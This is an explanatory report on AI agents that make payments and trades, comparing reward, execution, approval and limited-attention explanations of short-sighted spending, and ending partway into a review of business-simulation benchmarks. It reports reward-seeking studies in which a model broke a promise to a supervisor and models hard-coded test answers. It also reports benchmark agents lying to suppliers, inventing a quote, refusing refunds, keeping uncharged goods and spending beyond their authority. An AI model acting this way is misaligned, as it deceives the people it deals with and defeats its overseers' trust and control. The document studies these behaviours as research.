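# Short-term optimisation by AI agents that control payments and trades, and the effect of human approval

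## AI agents that handle money, and the difference between short-run and long-run value

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and takes actions on someone else's behalf. By 2026 card networks, brokers and software companies were giving such agents access to money through substitute card numbers, trading accounts and company budgets. The person or firm whose money the agent handles is its principal, the economists' term for anyone who delegates a decision. An agent can see the price, the finished order or the day's profit right away, but it may take months to find out whether the goods break or the customer comes back. The question is whether agents favour immediate results at the expense of later ones, and whether requiring a person to approve each transaction changes that.

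### What it means to control a transaction

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines software as a transacting agent when it can create or discharge obligations under delegated authority, for instance by paying for data, routing an order or signing a transfer. A program that only recommends a fund does not qualify, because somebody still has to buy it. The test does not depend on intelligence, so a crude script with access to a wallet may qualify, while a fluent customer-service bot that cannot commit its company to anything does not. A standing order would also pass, but it only repeats a decision that a person has already made. The agents discussed here choose the seller, the product, the timing and sometimes the price, and a principal can lose money through any of those choices even if every payment reaches the right recipient.

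ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, is an example of a shopping agent. Pogorelec (2026) describes the process in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. After a one-time card set-up, the agent prepares an order and shows the user the items, the cost and the card to be charged. The payment goes through only after the user confirms it with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The merchant never receives the real card number. It gets a token, a stand-in number from the card network that has a separate expiry date and security code, and the charge goes to the user's real card. The user approves the purchase, but the agent may already have discarded dozens of alternatives that the user never saw.

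An agent running a shop both spends and receives money. It orders stock, sets prices and decides whether to grant refunds, and its decisions today affect which customers come in next month. Companies have so far advertised agents for narrower jobs. Mastercard's example, reported in Fortune (2026), is a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch.

The largest example of a trading agent is the one the American broker Robinhood introduced in September 2026. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in plain English. The instructions can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock, or they can set up a "Loop", which checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold, or runs a strategy overnight. Market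 prices update constantly, so this agent gets more short-run feedback than any of the others, but hardly any of it indicates what the account will be worth in ten years.

A company's payments agent pays vendors, books travel and buys supplies. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that financial technology firms including Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate issue cards that such agents can use without an employee entering payment details for each purchase. Agents can also do treasury work. In one of Gong's examples, an agent may decide that the firm needs more cash on hand.

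### Grades of authority

How much an agent may do alone varies widely. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, distinguishes four levels. At Level 0, the agent advises and people take every action. At Level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically. At Level 3, people set only goals and constraints.

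That scale has no level for per-transaction approval, where a person must accept each payment before it goes through. Mao and colleagues call systems with this rule "co-pilots" and exclude them from their definition of an autonomous financial agent, which must act without such approval. The omission makes sense in a survey of what can go wrong without human oversight, but this report also examines the effect of human approval, so the table adds a level for it.

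| Grade of authority | What the person does | Level in Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Makes every payment | 0 |
| Per-transaction approval | Accepts or refuses each payment the agent prepares | None (a "co-pilot") |
| Selective approval | Decides only the payments that a rule sends for review | 1 |
| Free spending under a cap | Sets limits beforehand and reviews afterwards | 2 |
| Goals only | Sets aims and broad constraints | 3 |

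The grade depends on how the agent is set up, not on the software. A Robinhood customer can require confirmation before every trade or leave that setting off, so the same model with the same instructions can fall on different rows. The formal grade also doesn't always match the real one. What researchers call approval fatigue can end with a person accepting every request without reading it, which in effect grants the agent free spending, possibly with no cap.

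A spending cap limits a single payment or the total over a period. It limits how much can be lost, but not what the money is spent on. An agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). For example, an agent given a card with $500 a month for office supplies might spend $480 of it on a software subscription nobody wanted. This is overreach, meaning an action beyond what the principal asked for or would have allowed. Some payment systems therefore add a mandate, a recorded statement of what the agent may buy and on what terms.

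### Long-run value and the discount factor

Long-run value is what the principal gains over the whole period they care about, after returns, failures, repeat business and later costs. To add up gains that arrive at different times, economists weight each one by a power of a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If g₀ is the net gain now, g₁ the net gain one period later, and so on up to period T, then

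V = g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + … + δᵀg_T

With δ at 0.95, a dollar one period away counts as 95 cents and a dollar two periods away as about 90 cents. The length of the period matters as much as δ. A factor of 0.95 per year is close to an ordinary interest rate of 5%. With the same factor per month, a dollar a year away would count as 54 cents, and few firms would say they want to discount the future that steeply.

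An agent can fall short of long-run value, V, in three ways that look alike to an outside observer. It may follow a wrong proxy, a quantity it can observe immediately but that is a poor measure of long-run value. It may be myopic, giving later gains and losses less weight than the principal would. Or it may make an execution error, where it has the right goal but forgets, miscounts or fails to search.

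### A wrong proxy: the cheaper supplier

Suppose a payments agent must choose between two suppliers of the same part. Supplier A charges $10 per part, and 20% of its parts fail. Supplier B charges $12, and 2% of its parts fail. Each failure costs the firm $15 in returns, replacement and lost work.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Expected cost of failure | 0.20 × $15 = $3.00 | 0.02 × $15 = $0.30 |
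| Expected total cost | $13.00 | $12.30 |

An agent that minimises price picks A and spends $10,000 on a thousand parts, for which B would have invoiced $12,000. But the expected total cost is $13,000 with A and $12,300 with B, so the firm can expect to be $700 worse off. A manager who approves each order and sees only the items and the order total would see the same misleadingly low figure as the agent.

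Price is sometimes a good guide. If a failure costs c dollars, A is the better choice when 10 + 0.20c is less than 12 + 0.02c, that is, when c is below about $11.11. The cheapest offer is probably right for paper clips but probably wrong for a part that can stop a production line, and an agent given only the two prices cannot tell which case it is in.

### Myopia: $100 now or $20 ten times

Now take an agent running a shop. By refusing a disputed refund it can keep $100 today. By granting the refund it keeps a customer who brings in $20 of profit in each of ten periods, the first of them at once. The undiscounted stream comes to $200. Its discounted value is

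20 × (1 − δ¹⁰) / (1 − δ)

At a discount factor of 0.7, the stream of payments is worth about $65, so the agent should take the $100. At 0.95 it is worth about $160, so the agent should keep the customer. The difference comes from the later payments, since the tenth is worth $12.60 at 0.95 and 81 cents at 0.7. The better choice changes at a factor of roughly 0.83.

Taking the $100 is therefore not a fault in itself. A shop that cannot pay its rent on Friday may have good reason to discount steeply, and an agent that takes the cash serves it well. Myopia is a mismatch between the weights that the agent and its principal put on future money. A language model is not normally given a value of δ, so an observer has to infer it from the model's choices. This is difficult because doubt about the future reduces the value of later payments in the same way as impatience. Suppose the owner's factor is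 0.95 but the customer has a 10% chance of leaving after each period. The effective factor falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the stream is worth about $109. If the chance of leaving rises to 15%, the stream is worth about $92, which is less than the $100. An agent that takes the $100 may therefore have a short horizon, or it may estimate, perhaps correctly, that the customer is likely to leave.

A short horizon can also come from the principal. If an owner tells the agent to maximise this month's profit, the owner has chosen a proxy and the agent is following it. The agent is myopic only if it knew that all ten periods counted and still discounted the later ones too heavily.

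### Telling the three faults apart

The supplier example can produce the same bad order by all three routes. The price-minimising agent has already chosen A. If the cost of a failure arrives one period after the purchase, an agent with the right figures but a discount factor of 0.7 also orders from A, because it calculates the cost of A as 10 + 0.7 × 3.00 = $12.10 and the cost of B as 12 + 0.7 × 0.30 = $12.21. With a discount factor of 0.95, the costs would be $12.85 for A and about $12.29 for B, and it would order from B. An agent that aims for the lowest expected total cost and weighs the future exactly as the firm does may still order from A because it wrongly recorded A's failure rate as 2% or did not search far enough to find B.

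The causes produce identical receipts, so telling them apart requires changing the conditions. If the agent switches to B when its instructions name total cost instead of price, it was following a bad proxy. If it switches when the cost of failure is due immediately, it was discounting too steeply. If it switches when given a correct table of failure rates and a calculator, it had made an execution error. Execution errors also tend to vary in direction, with some purchases too cheap and others too expensive, whereas a bad proxy or a short horizon skews purchases the same way every time. This pattern is only suggestive, because an agent that always leaves out returns will also err in one direction.

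Real failures are likely to mix execution errors with pursuit of the wrong goal. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend, picks a hotel a 40-minute journey from the beach, and agrees to revised terms from the airline's agent that no longer include checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The wrong weekend looks like an execution error. The distant hotel and missing bags look more like the result of treating the headline price as the goal, though nobody could be sure without seeing the agent's reasoning or running a second trial.

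### How far agents may move money in late 2026

AI agents that handle money have gone furthest in trading. Robinhood made its agents available to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September 2026. Each agent trades from a dedicated account, the customer can limit how much it trades at a time, and approval before a trade is optional. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts through an earlier, more technical version, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced all of that activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day. Even if only one in ten of these were a trade, a customer who chose to approve every trade would have about 20 to review each day.

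Other brokers are stricter. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the German bank Scalable Capital let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok from August 2026, but required customers to approve trades and barred the assistants from making payments or withdrawals. In April, Gong (2026) forecast in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that agents would, in the near term, be supervised and work within human decision processes. Scalable Capital's approach fits that forecast, while a Robinhood loop that trades overnight with confirmation switched off fits it less well.

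Consumer shopping by AI agents remains small and closely supervised. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, but the wallet is open only to Pro subscribers in the United States, and every purchase needs a security check. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. Visa and OpenAI had described similar controls in June, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Wagman expects and welcomes the change, because an agent that needs approval for everything is only "a faster checkout button".

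Companies already give agents cards with spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies, but their chief financial officers (CFOs) hesitate over larger sums. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of CFOs said they would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, and fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

Several large American banks have moved to keep outside agents away from customers' accounts, Abdullahi reported in October in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that month that the bank was blocking these agents from logging in or acting on accounts. By 13 November it was also stopping agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had handed over the card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit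 Cards* (2026). Dimon's stated reason for the account block was security, which does not protect a customer whose agent has proper authority but poor judgement.

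## Four views of why agents spend badly and what human approval does

Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about why agents spend badly and what to do about it, with two main views on the cause and two on human approval. The reward view is that agents pursue whatever their training rewarded, so the reward has to change. The execution view is that agents have the right aim but carry it out poorly, and that better models and tools will fix this. The approval view is that a person should approve each payment, whatever the cause of bad spending. The limited-attention view is that such approval is weak protection, because people stop looking closely and can rarely tell from a single payment what is wrong. These views can be combined. For example, a firm might blame the reward and still want a person to approve every payment.

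### The reward view

Developers train most of the models behind agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, usually a program or another model, can use only the information available when it scores. If it scores the purchase of a machine part at checkout, the score won't reflect the part breaking three months later.

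Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A firm that wants profit may reward low purchase prices because buying cheaply usually helps. An agent trained on that reward will probably keep choosing a $10 part over a more reliable $12 one.

Plenty of evidence shows that models learn to chase scores. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and playing down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, one of them based on a proxy metric. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

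The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how strongly the choice of reward can matter. It predicted how RL would change a behaviour by measuring beforehand how common the behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. The prediction used a replicator equation, which biologists use to model how a gene spreads. In the equation's simplest form, a behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence) rise by the same amount each round. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts has log-odds of about −4.6. If each round added 0.05, it would appear in half of all attempts after about 92 rounds.

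The researchers fitted one constant to a single training run and used it to predict the gains for separate parts of the reward. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The same constant also let them predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This supports the reward view fairly directly, because it suggests that the same model can develop better or worse habits depending on what developers reward.

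### Stein's model of managers who inflate earnings

Economists debated a similar problem in human managers long before AI agents existed. Critics complained that managers sacrificed the future to raise this year's earnings and, with them, the share price. Many economists replied that investors would not be fooled, so a manager who wanted a high share price had no reason to do this. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed that managers could have a reason to do it even if investors were never fooled.

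In the model, a firm has natural earnings each year, which are partly lasting and partly temporary. Nobody can observe the two parts separately. The manager can secretly add b dollars to this year's earnings by giving up c(b) dollars next year:

reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

A manager might borrow from future earnings by cutting customer service or by charging prices that drive customers away later. Investors cannot see this borrowing because it is mixed in with ordinary costs. If r is the yearly return that investors require, the first borrowed dollar costs 1 + r dollars next year. Each further dollar costs more, since the manager gives up the least profitable projects first. The firm is therefore worth most in the long run when the manager borrows nothing (b = 0).

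The manager sells a fraction π (pi) of their shares at today's price, P, and keeps the rest. With e for reported earnings, the manager maximises

e(this year) + πP + (1 − π) × e(next year) / (1 + r)

Investors use reported earnings to forecast future ones. They give the latest figure a weight α₀ (alpha-zero), which is near 1 if changes in earnings tend to last and near 0 if they are mostly noise. One more dollar of reported earnings raises the forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars, and so raises the share price by α₀/r. The manager borrows until the gain from another dollar equals its cost:

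c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

Here c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. Suppose r is 10%, α₀ is 0.5 and the manager sells a tenth of their shares. Each extra dollar of earnings then adds $5 to the share price, and the manager will give up about $1.83 next year to report one more dollar now. In effect, the manager rejects any hidden investment that returns less than 83%, although shareholders would accept 10%. The $1.83 rises to $2.75 if the manager sells a fifth of their shares and falls to $1.10 if they sell none, in which case the borrowing stops.

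Investors can work this out, so they subtract the amount they expect the manager to have added to reported earnings. But if the manager stopped, investors would make the same subtraction from honest earnings and undervalue the firm. If investors expected honesty, the manager would gain by secretly borrowing from future earnings. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. The firm even reports lower earnings than an honest one would, because every year it repays more than it borrows.

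Share prices tended to rise when firms announced new investments, and the economist Michael Jensen inferred that managers had no reason to underinvest. Stein used the model to argue that prices would also rise if managers were underinvesting, because they would accept and announce only extremely profitable projects. Similarly, someone who approves an agent's purchases may be pleased with every long-term investment it proposes and never learn about the good ones it left out.

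More recent work suggests that such cuts can also inform investors. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, model managers who know that a fall in their firm's value is temporary. These managers underinvest to raise earnings and show investors that the firm is strong, while firms with the best fundamentals don't need to. Short-term behaviour can therefore be a response to an evaluator's uncertainty as well as a way to mislead the evaluator.

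### Which of Stein's assumptions hold for an AI agent

Stein's manager cares about today's share price because they are about to sell shares. A language model owns no shares, but selection can create a similar pressure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that keep the copies of a model whose actions earned a reward and drop the others. After deployment, a customer may give the next job to the copy that completed the last one. If selection happens before anyone knows the later consequences, early results matter too much. In Stein's formula, π would then stand for the weight given to the early evaluation. As π approaches 1, the amount the agent would give up next year for a dollar now grows without limit.

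The assumption that borrowing is hidden is only partly true of agents. Investors can't watch everything a manager does, but a principal can record every message and payment an agent sends. Those records still don't show how much a customer who was refused a refund would have spent later, or which better supplier the agent never looked up. A shop agent might handle both customer service and pricing, which are two of Stein's examples of hidden investment.

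Investors in the model also rely on current earnings because they are unsure how good the firm is. A shop owner could test an agent in thousands of simulated months before using it, so one real month should change the owner's opinion very little. That would make α₀ small and weaken the temptation. The temptation returns if the owner looks only at the first month's profit when deciding whether to keep the agent.

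In Stein's model, managers keep inflating current earnings because investors cannot promise to ignore them. An AI agent's principal or developer can make such a promise, for example by rewarding a purchase only after the return period ends. This is probably the best reason to think that AI agents are easier to fix than managers. But agents may be worse in another respect, because a simple grader that rewards today's profit does not correct for inflated profits as Stein's investors do, so the agent can fool it.

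Finally, Stein's manager thinks about what investors will believe, but an agent may have short-sighted habits without that reasoning, because training reinforced them. Experiments could test whether models also act on beliefs about their graders.

### Two studies of reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published experiments on reward-seeking, their term for a model acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The experiments appear in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. In those cases, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one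 trying to help the user.

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then measured

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

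A positive gap means the model sides with the grader over the users. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law replaced the users.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

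They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers also checked their method on a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Its grader gap on coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

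These results suggest that changing the reward can change behaviour a lot. They also show a weakness in that solution, since the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave badly when nobody is grading it. However, the experiments involved no payments, and the checkpoints were not finished products. Reward-seeking also differs from myopia, because a reward-seeking agent would have a reason to plan ten years ahead if its grader measured ten years of profit.

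In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several RL set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Finding out what the score counts, for example, helps in simulated shops, trading games and coding tests, while reordering cola on Thursdays may help in only one shop. If the prediction is right, training an agent on many kinds of business could make it both more competent and more inclined to seek reward.

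### The execution view

Many losses look like plain mistakes. Andon Labs, a company that has models run a simulated vending business, reported in 2025 that models failed when they misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Such mistakes lose money now as well as later, so even an agent that cared only about this week's profit would want to avoid them. People who hold the execution view conclude that agents that make these mistakes need a better memory, a reliable ledger and a calculator rather than a different goal.

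They can also point out that small gains in reliability make a big difference in long jobs. Suppose that running a shop for a month takes 200 steps and that any mistake is costly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of finishing the month without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. An observer who saw only the two agents' accounts might think that the second cared more about the future, when it only made fewer mistakes. They may add that the o3 checkpoints lacked safety training, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of the products people use.

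The main problem with the execution view is that skill helps an agent pursue a bad goal as well as a good one. An agent that minimises price and becomes better at searching may find a $9 part that fails even more often than the $10 one. Progress can also be uneven. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research by Yin and colleagues which found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made "tool hallucination" worse. This includes calling tools that don't exist and giving real tools the wrong inputs. In a purchasing system, a wrong input could be an order for 1,000 parts instead of 100. Better models will probably remove many execution errors, but that wouldn't show that agents had the right aim all along.

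### The approval view

Supporters of approval don't need to know why an agent spends badly. A person can refuse a bad payment before the money leaves the account, whether the cause is a wrong proxy, a short horizon or a typing error. Customers can also start requiring approval immediately, while only the developer can retrain the model.

The principal often knows things that the agent doesn't. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, a parent would immediately notice flights for the wrong weekend. Mitchell and colleagues, who criticise current forms of oversight, give another reason to involve a person. Agents can act in so many ways that developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen.

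The approval view has support in law and business. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, intervene and override it. Scalable Capital and ChatGPT Wallet already go further by requiring a person to approve every transaction.

But approval could create a new proxy. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader. If a developer trains an agent on people's decisions to accept or refuse, a reward-seeking agent has a reason to propose whatever people tend to accept. That might be a good purchase or just one with a low price and delivery terms further down the screen, where people may miss them.

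### The limited-attention view

Mitchell and colleagues argue most clearly that approval protects people poorly. They say that users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent. Repeated requests for permission then lead to approval fatigue. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree more readily if they see it before forming their own opinion.

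The harm to human oversight may outlast short-term fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", drawing on the "irony of automation", Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a system does more of the work, its operator loses the skills and knowledge needed to step in. A manager who hasn't compared suppliers for two years may no longer recognise a bad quote. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers use poor oversight as training data and so reinforce the problem.

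Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers who supervise coding agents. Approving a payment may be easier than reviewing code, since most people understand a price and a product. The researchers want to keep oversight, and they recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training that helps people notice their own fatigue, rotation of supervisors, and practice that keeps supervisors' skills fresh.

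Even a reviewer who never got tired would miss some losses. Suppose an agent overpays by $2 per order on average, while fair prices for similar orders vary with a standard deviation of $20. The reviewer can learn almost nothing from one order, and would need about 400 before the average overpayment was twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Someone who approves orders one at a time sees all 400 but may never calculate the average. Other harms, such as a part that will fail next month, aren't visible when the payment is approved. Supporters of approval could answer that the screen should show totals and past failure rates, but the reviewer would then have to judge the agent's pattern of spending as well as each payment.

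### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different predictions about the same three changes. In the table, the gap is how much more long-run value an agent could have produced with the same money and information. Delayed rewards are training rewards given only after the later costs and benefits are clear.

| View | If models improve | If rewards are delayed | If a person approves each payment |
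|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The gap remains or grows, because agents get better at raising the score | The gap shrinks | The gap barely changes if the person sees the same short-run figures as the grader |
| Execution | The gap shrinks, especially in long jobs | Little changes, and training may get harder because more decisions come before each score | The person catches obvious slips, but fewer remain to catch as models improve |
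| Approval | The person refuses fewer payments but still prevents some losses | The agent proposes better payments, but some still need refusing | Losses fall, whatever their cause |
| Limited attention | People trust the agent more and check less, so they miss more of the remaining errors | Better proposals reduce losses, but people check no more carefully | Losses fall at first, then the benefit fades as requests accumulate, and people still miss slow patterns |

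## Whether agents running a business give up later profit for present gain

Researchers can test the reward and execution views by giving an agent a simulated business to run for a year. An agent that gives up later profit for present gain can be expected to buy cheap goods that fail, lose customers over small refunds, or do well early and badly later. Agents in these tests earn far less than good human players would, but most of the shortfall seems to come from inactivity, forgetting and weak bargaining. The clearest incentive to give up later profit comes from the scoring, which often doesn't count anything the business could earn after the last day.

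### A vending machine for a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The site fee is $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay it for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

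In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Grok 4.7 had $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 had $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. The research organisation Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's balance. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because that figure is a projection of what good play could earn, not an average of people's results.

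Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and bought stock at good prices. Both habits fit the execution view, and so does the improvement between versions, with GPT-6 Sol making 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps, bargained weakly, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

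An agent may place small orders because it values cash now over larger savings later, or because it distrusts its suppliers and wants to limit its losses. Suppose an agent needs 200 cans and can buy them all at once for 90 cents each or 20 at a time for $1.20 each. The bulk order saves $60, but if the supplier takes the money and disappears, the agent loses $180 instead of $24. The bulk order is better on average only if the chance of that is below about 28%. Fable 5.2 may therefore have been patient but too suspicious. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing delivery and seeing whether it still placed small orders.

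Some agents also treated customers and suppliers badly. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 refused refunds and that Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests. Opus 5.5 also multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had invented. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

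Whether refusing refunds is short-sighted depends on what customers do next. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. If a refusal doesn't reduce later sales, an agent that wants the highest final balance should refuse, however much it values later profit. The fault would then lie in the score, a poor proxy that leaves out goodwill a real owner would want to keep. An agent can also be too generous. In Project Vend, Claude ran a real shop for Anthropic, and its eagerness to please made it easy to exploit. A better test of short-sightedness would make customers stay away for months after being refused a refund, and would tell the agent that they do this.

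Lying to suppliers does not seem necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie. Good sourcing and steady work probably matter more.

### An online store with delayed refunds

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses real data from a Chinese wholesale site to simulate an online store in which many consequences of an agent's decisions arrive late. The agent runs the store for 365 days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. It can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843. The store holds no stock, so it pays a supplier for each item as soon as a customer orders it, but receives the customer's money only after delivery and a further delay. Meanwhile the customer may cancel, demand a refund or leave a bad review. Refunds and bad reviews lower the store's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells.

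The researchers tested eight models with two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. ReAct is a minimal framework, while Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. Each combination ran three times, for 48 runs in all. Three people who had never sold online also ran stores, as did a simple program that followed fixed rules.

| | Three people | Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | Fixed rules |
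|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final net assets (yuan) | 217,610 | 59,460 | 52,930 | 24,480 |
| Value of sales (yuan) | 608,060 | 116,760 | 133,070 | 53,370 |
| Profit margin | 35.3% | 46.9% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| Orders | 9,442 | 1,929 | 3,251 | 1,605 |
| Orders with problems | 12.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Fines per order (yuan) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with 27.3% of the human average. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than the fixed rules.

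The main difference between the agents and the people was how much they sold. The people accepted a lower margin and sold about five times as much as Qwen3.7-Max. They also bought more expensive products as their cash grew, and returned to cheaper ones when the expensive ones sold poorly. Chasing quick sales of bad products does not seem to explain why the agents did worse than the people, because it should have given them many more problem orders. Most agents had only somewhat more, and GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer but still finished with less than a quarter of the people's assets.

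Inactivity explains much of the missing volume. An agent could act twice a day, and Shi and colleagues measured how often each one used a tool during its least active 30 days. The people used one at every opportunity, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes at 22% of them, and Kimi K2.6 with ReAct at 11%. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. Giving up saved it almost nothing at the time, so it was hardly trading later profit for present gain.

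False beliefs also did lasting damage. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, although demand for each product did not depend on which others were sold. Its store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

An execution error can easily pass for myopia. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty places in its store, with 83 days still to go. Anyone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it no longer cared about the future. It corrected the error once day 285 had passed, and a calendar would have been enough to prevent it.

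The same models, given the same goal, also finished with 53% more on average in the Hermes framework than in ReAct. Results ranged from a 188% gain for Qwen3.7-Max to a 4% loss for Kimi K2.6, and three runs per combination of model and framework is a small sample. Still, better tools should not help that much if the main problem is impatience.

The agents' handling of refunds is harder to interpret. In the runs that Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to particular products and replaced those products, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its products unchanged after refunds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have failed to connect the refunds with the products, or it may have given too little weight to later refunds to drop a product that was selling. Giving agents a daily table of refunds by product would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that still kept the worst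 products would probably be giving later losses too little weight.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, found similar passivity among 100 agents living and working in a simulated Nepalese town. The researchers gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each, and about 97% of the money was still unspent 13 simulated days later. Business owners hardly ever changed their prices, even in runs where far more tourists came and revenue rose more than fourfold. Most runs used one fairly small model, and the agents weren't competing for profit, but impatient agents would presumably have spent the money.

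### The top earner and the dishonest suppliers

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each and a simulated year to run up to four online stores. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent. Fixed rules set each supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only writes the messages. This makes comparisons fairer than in Vending-Bench 2, where a supplier's decisions can vary from run to run.

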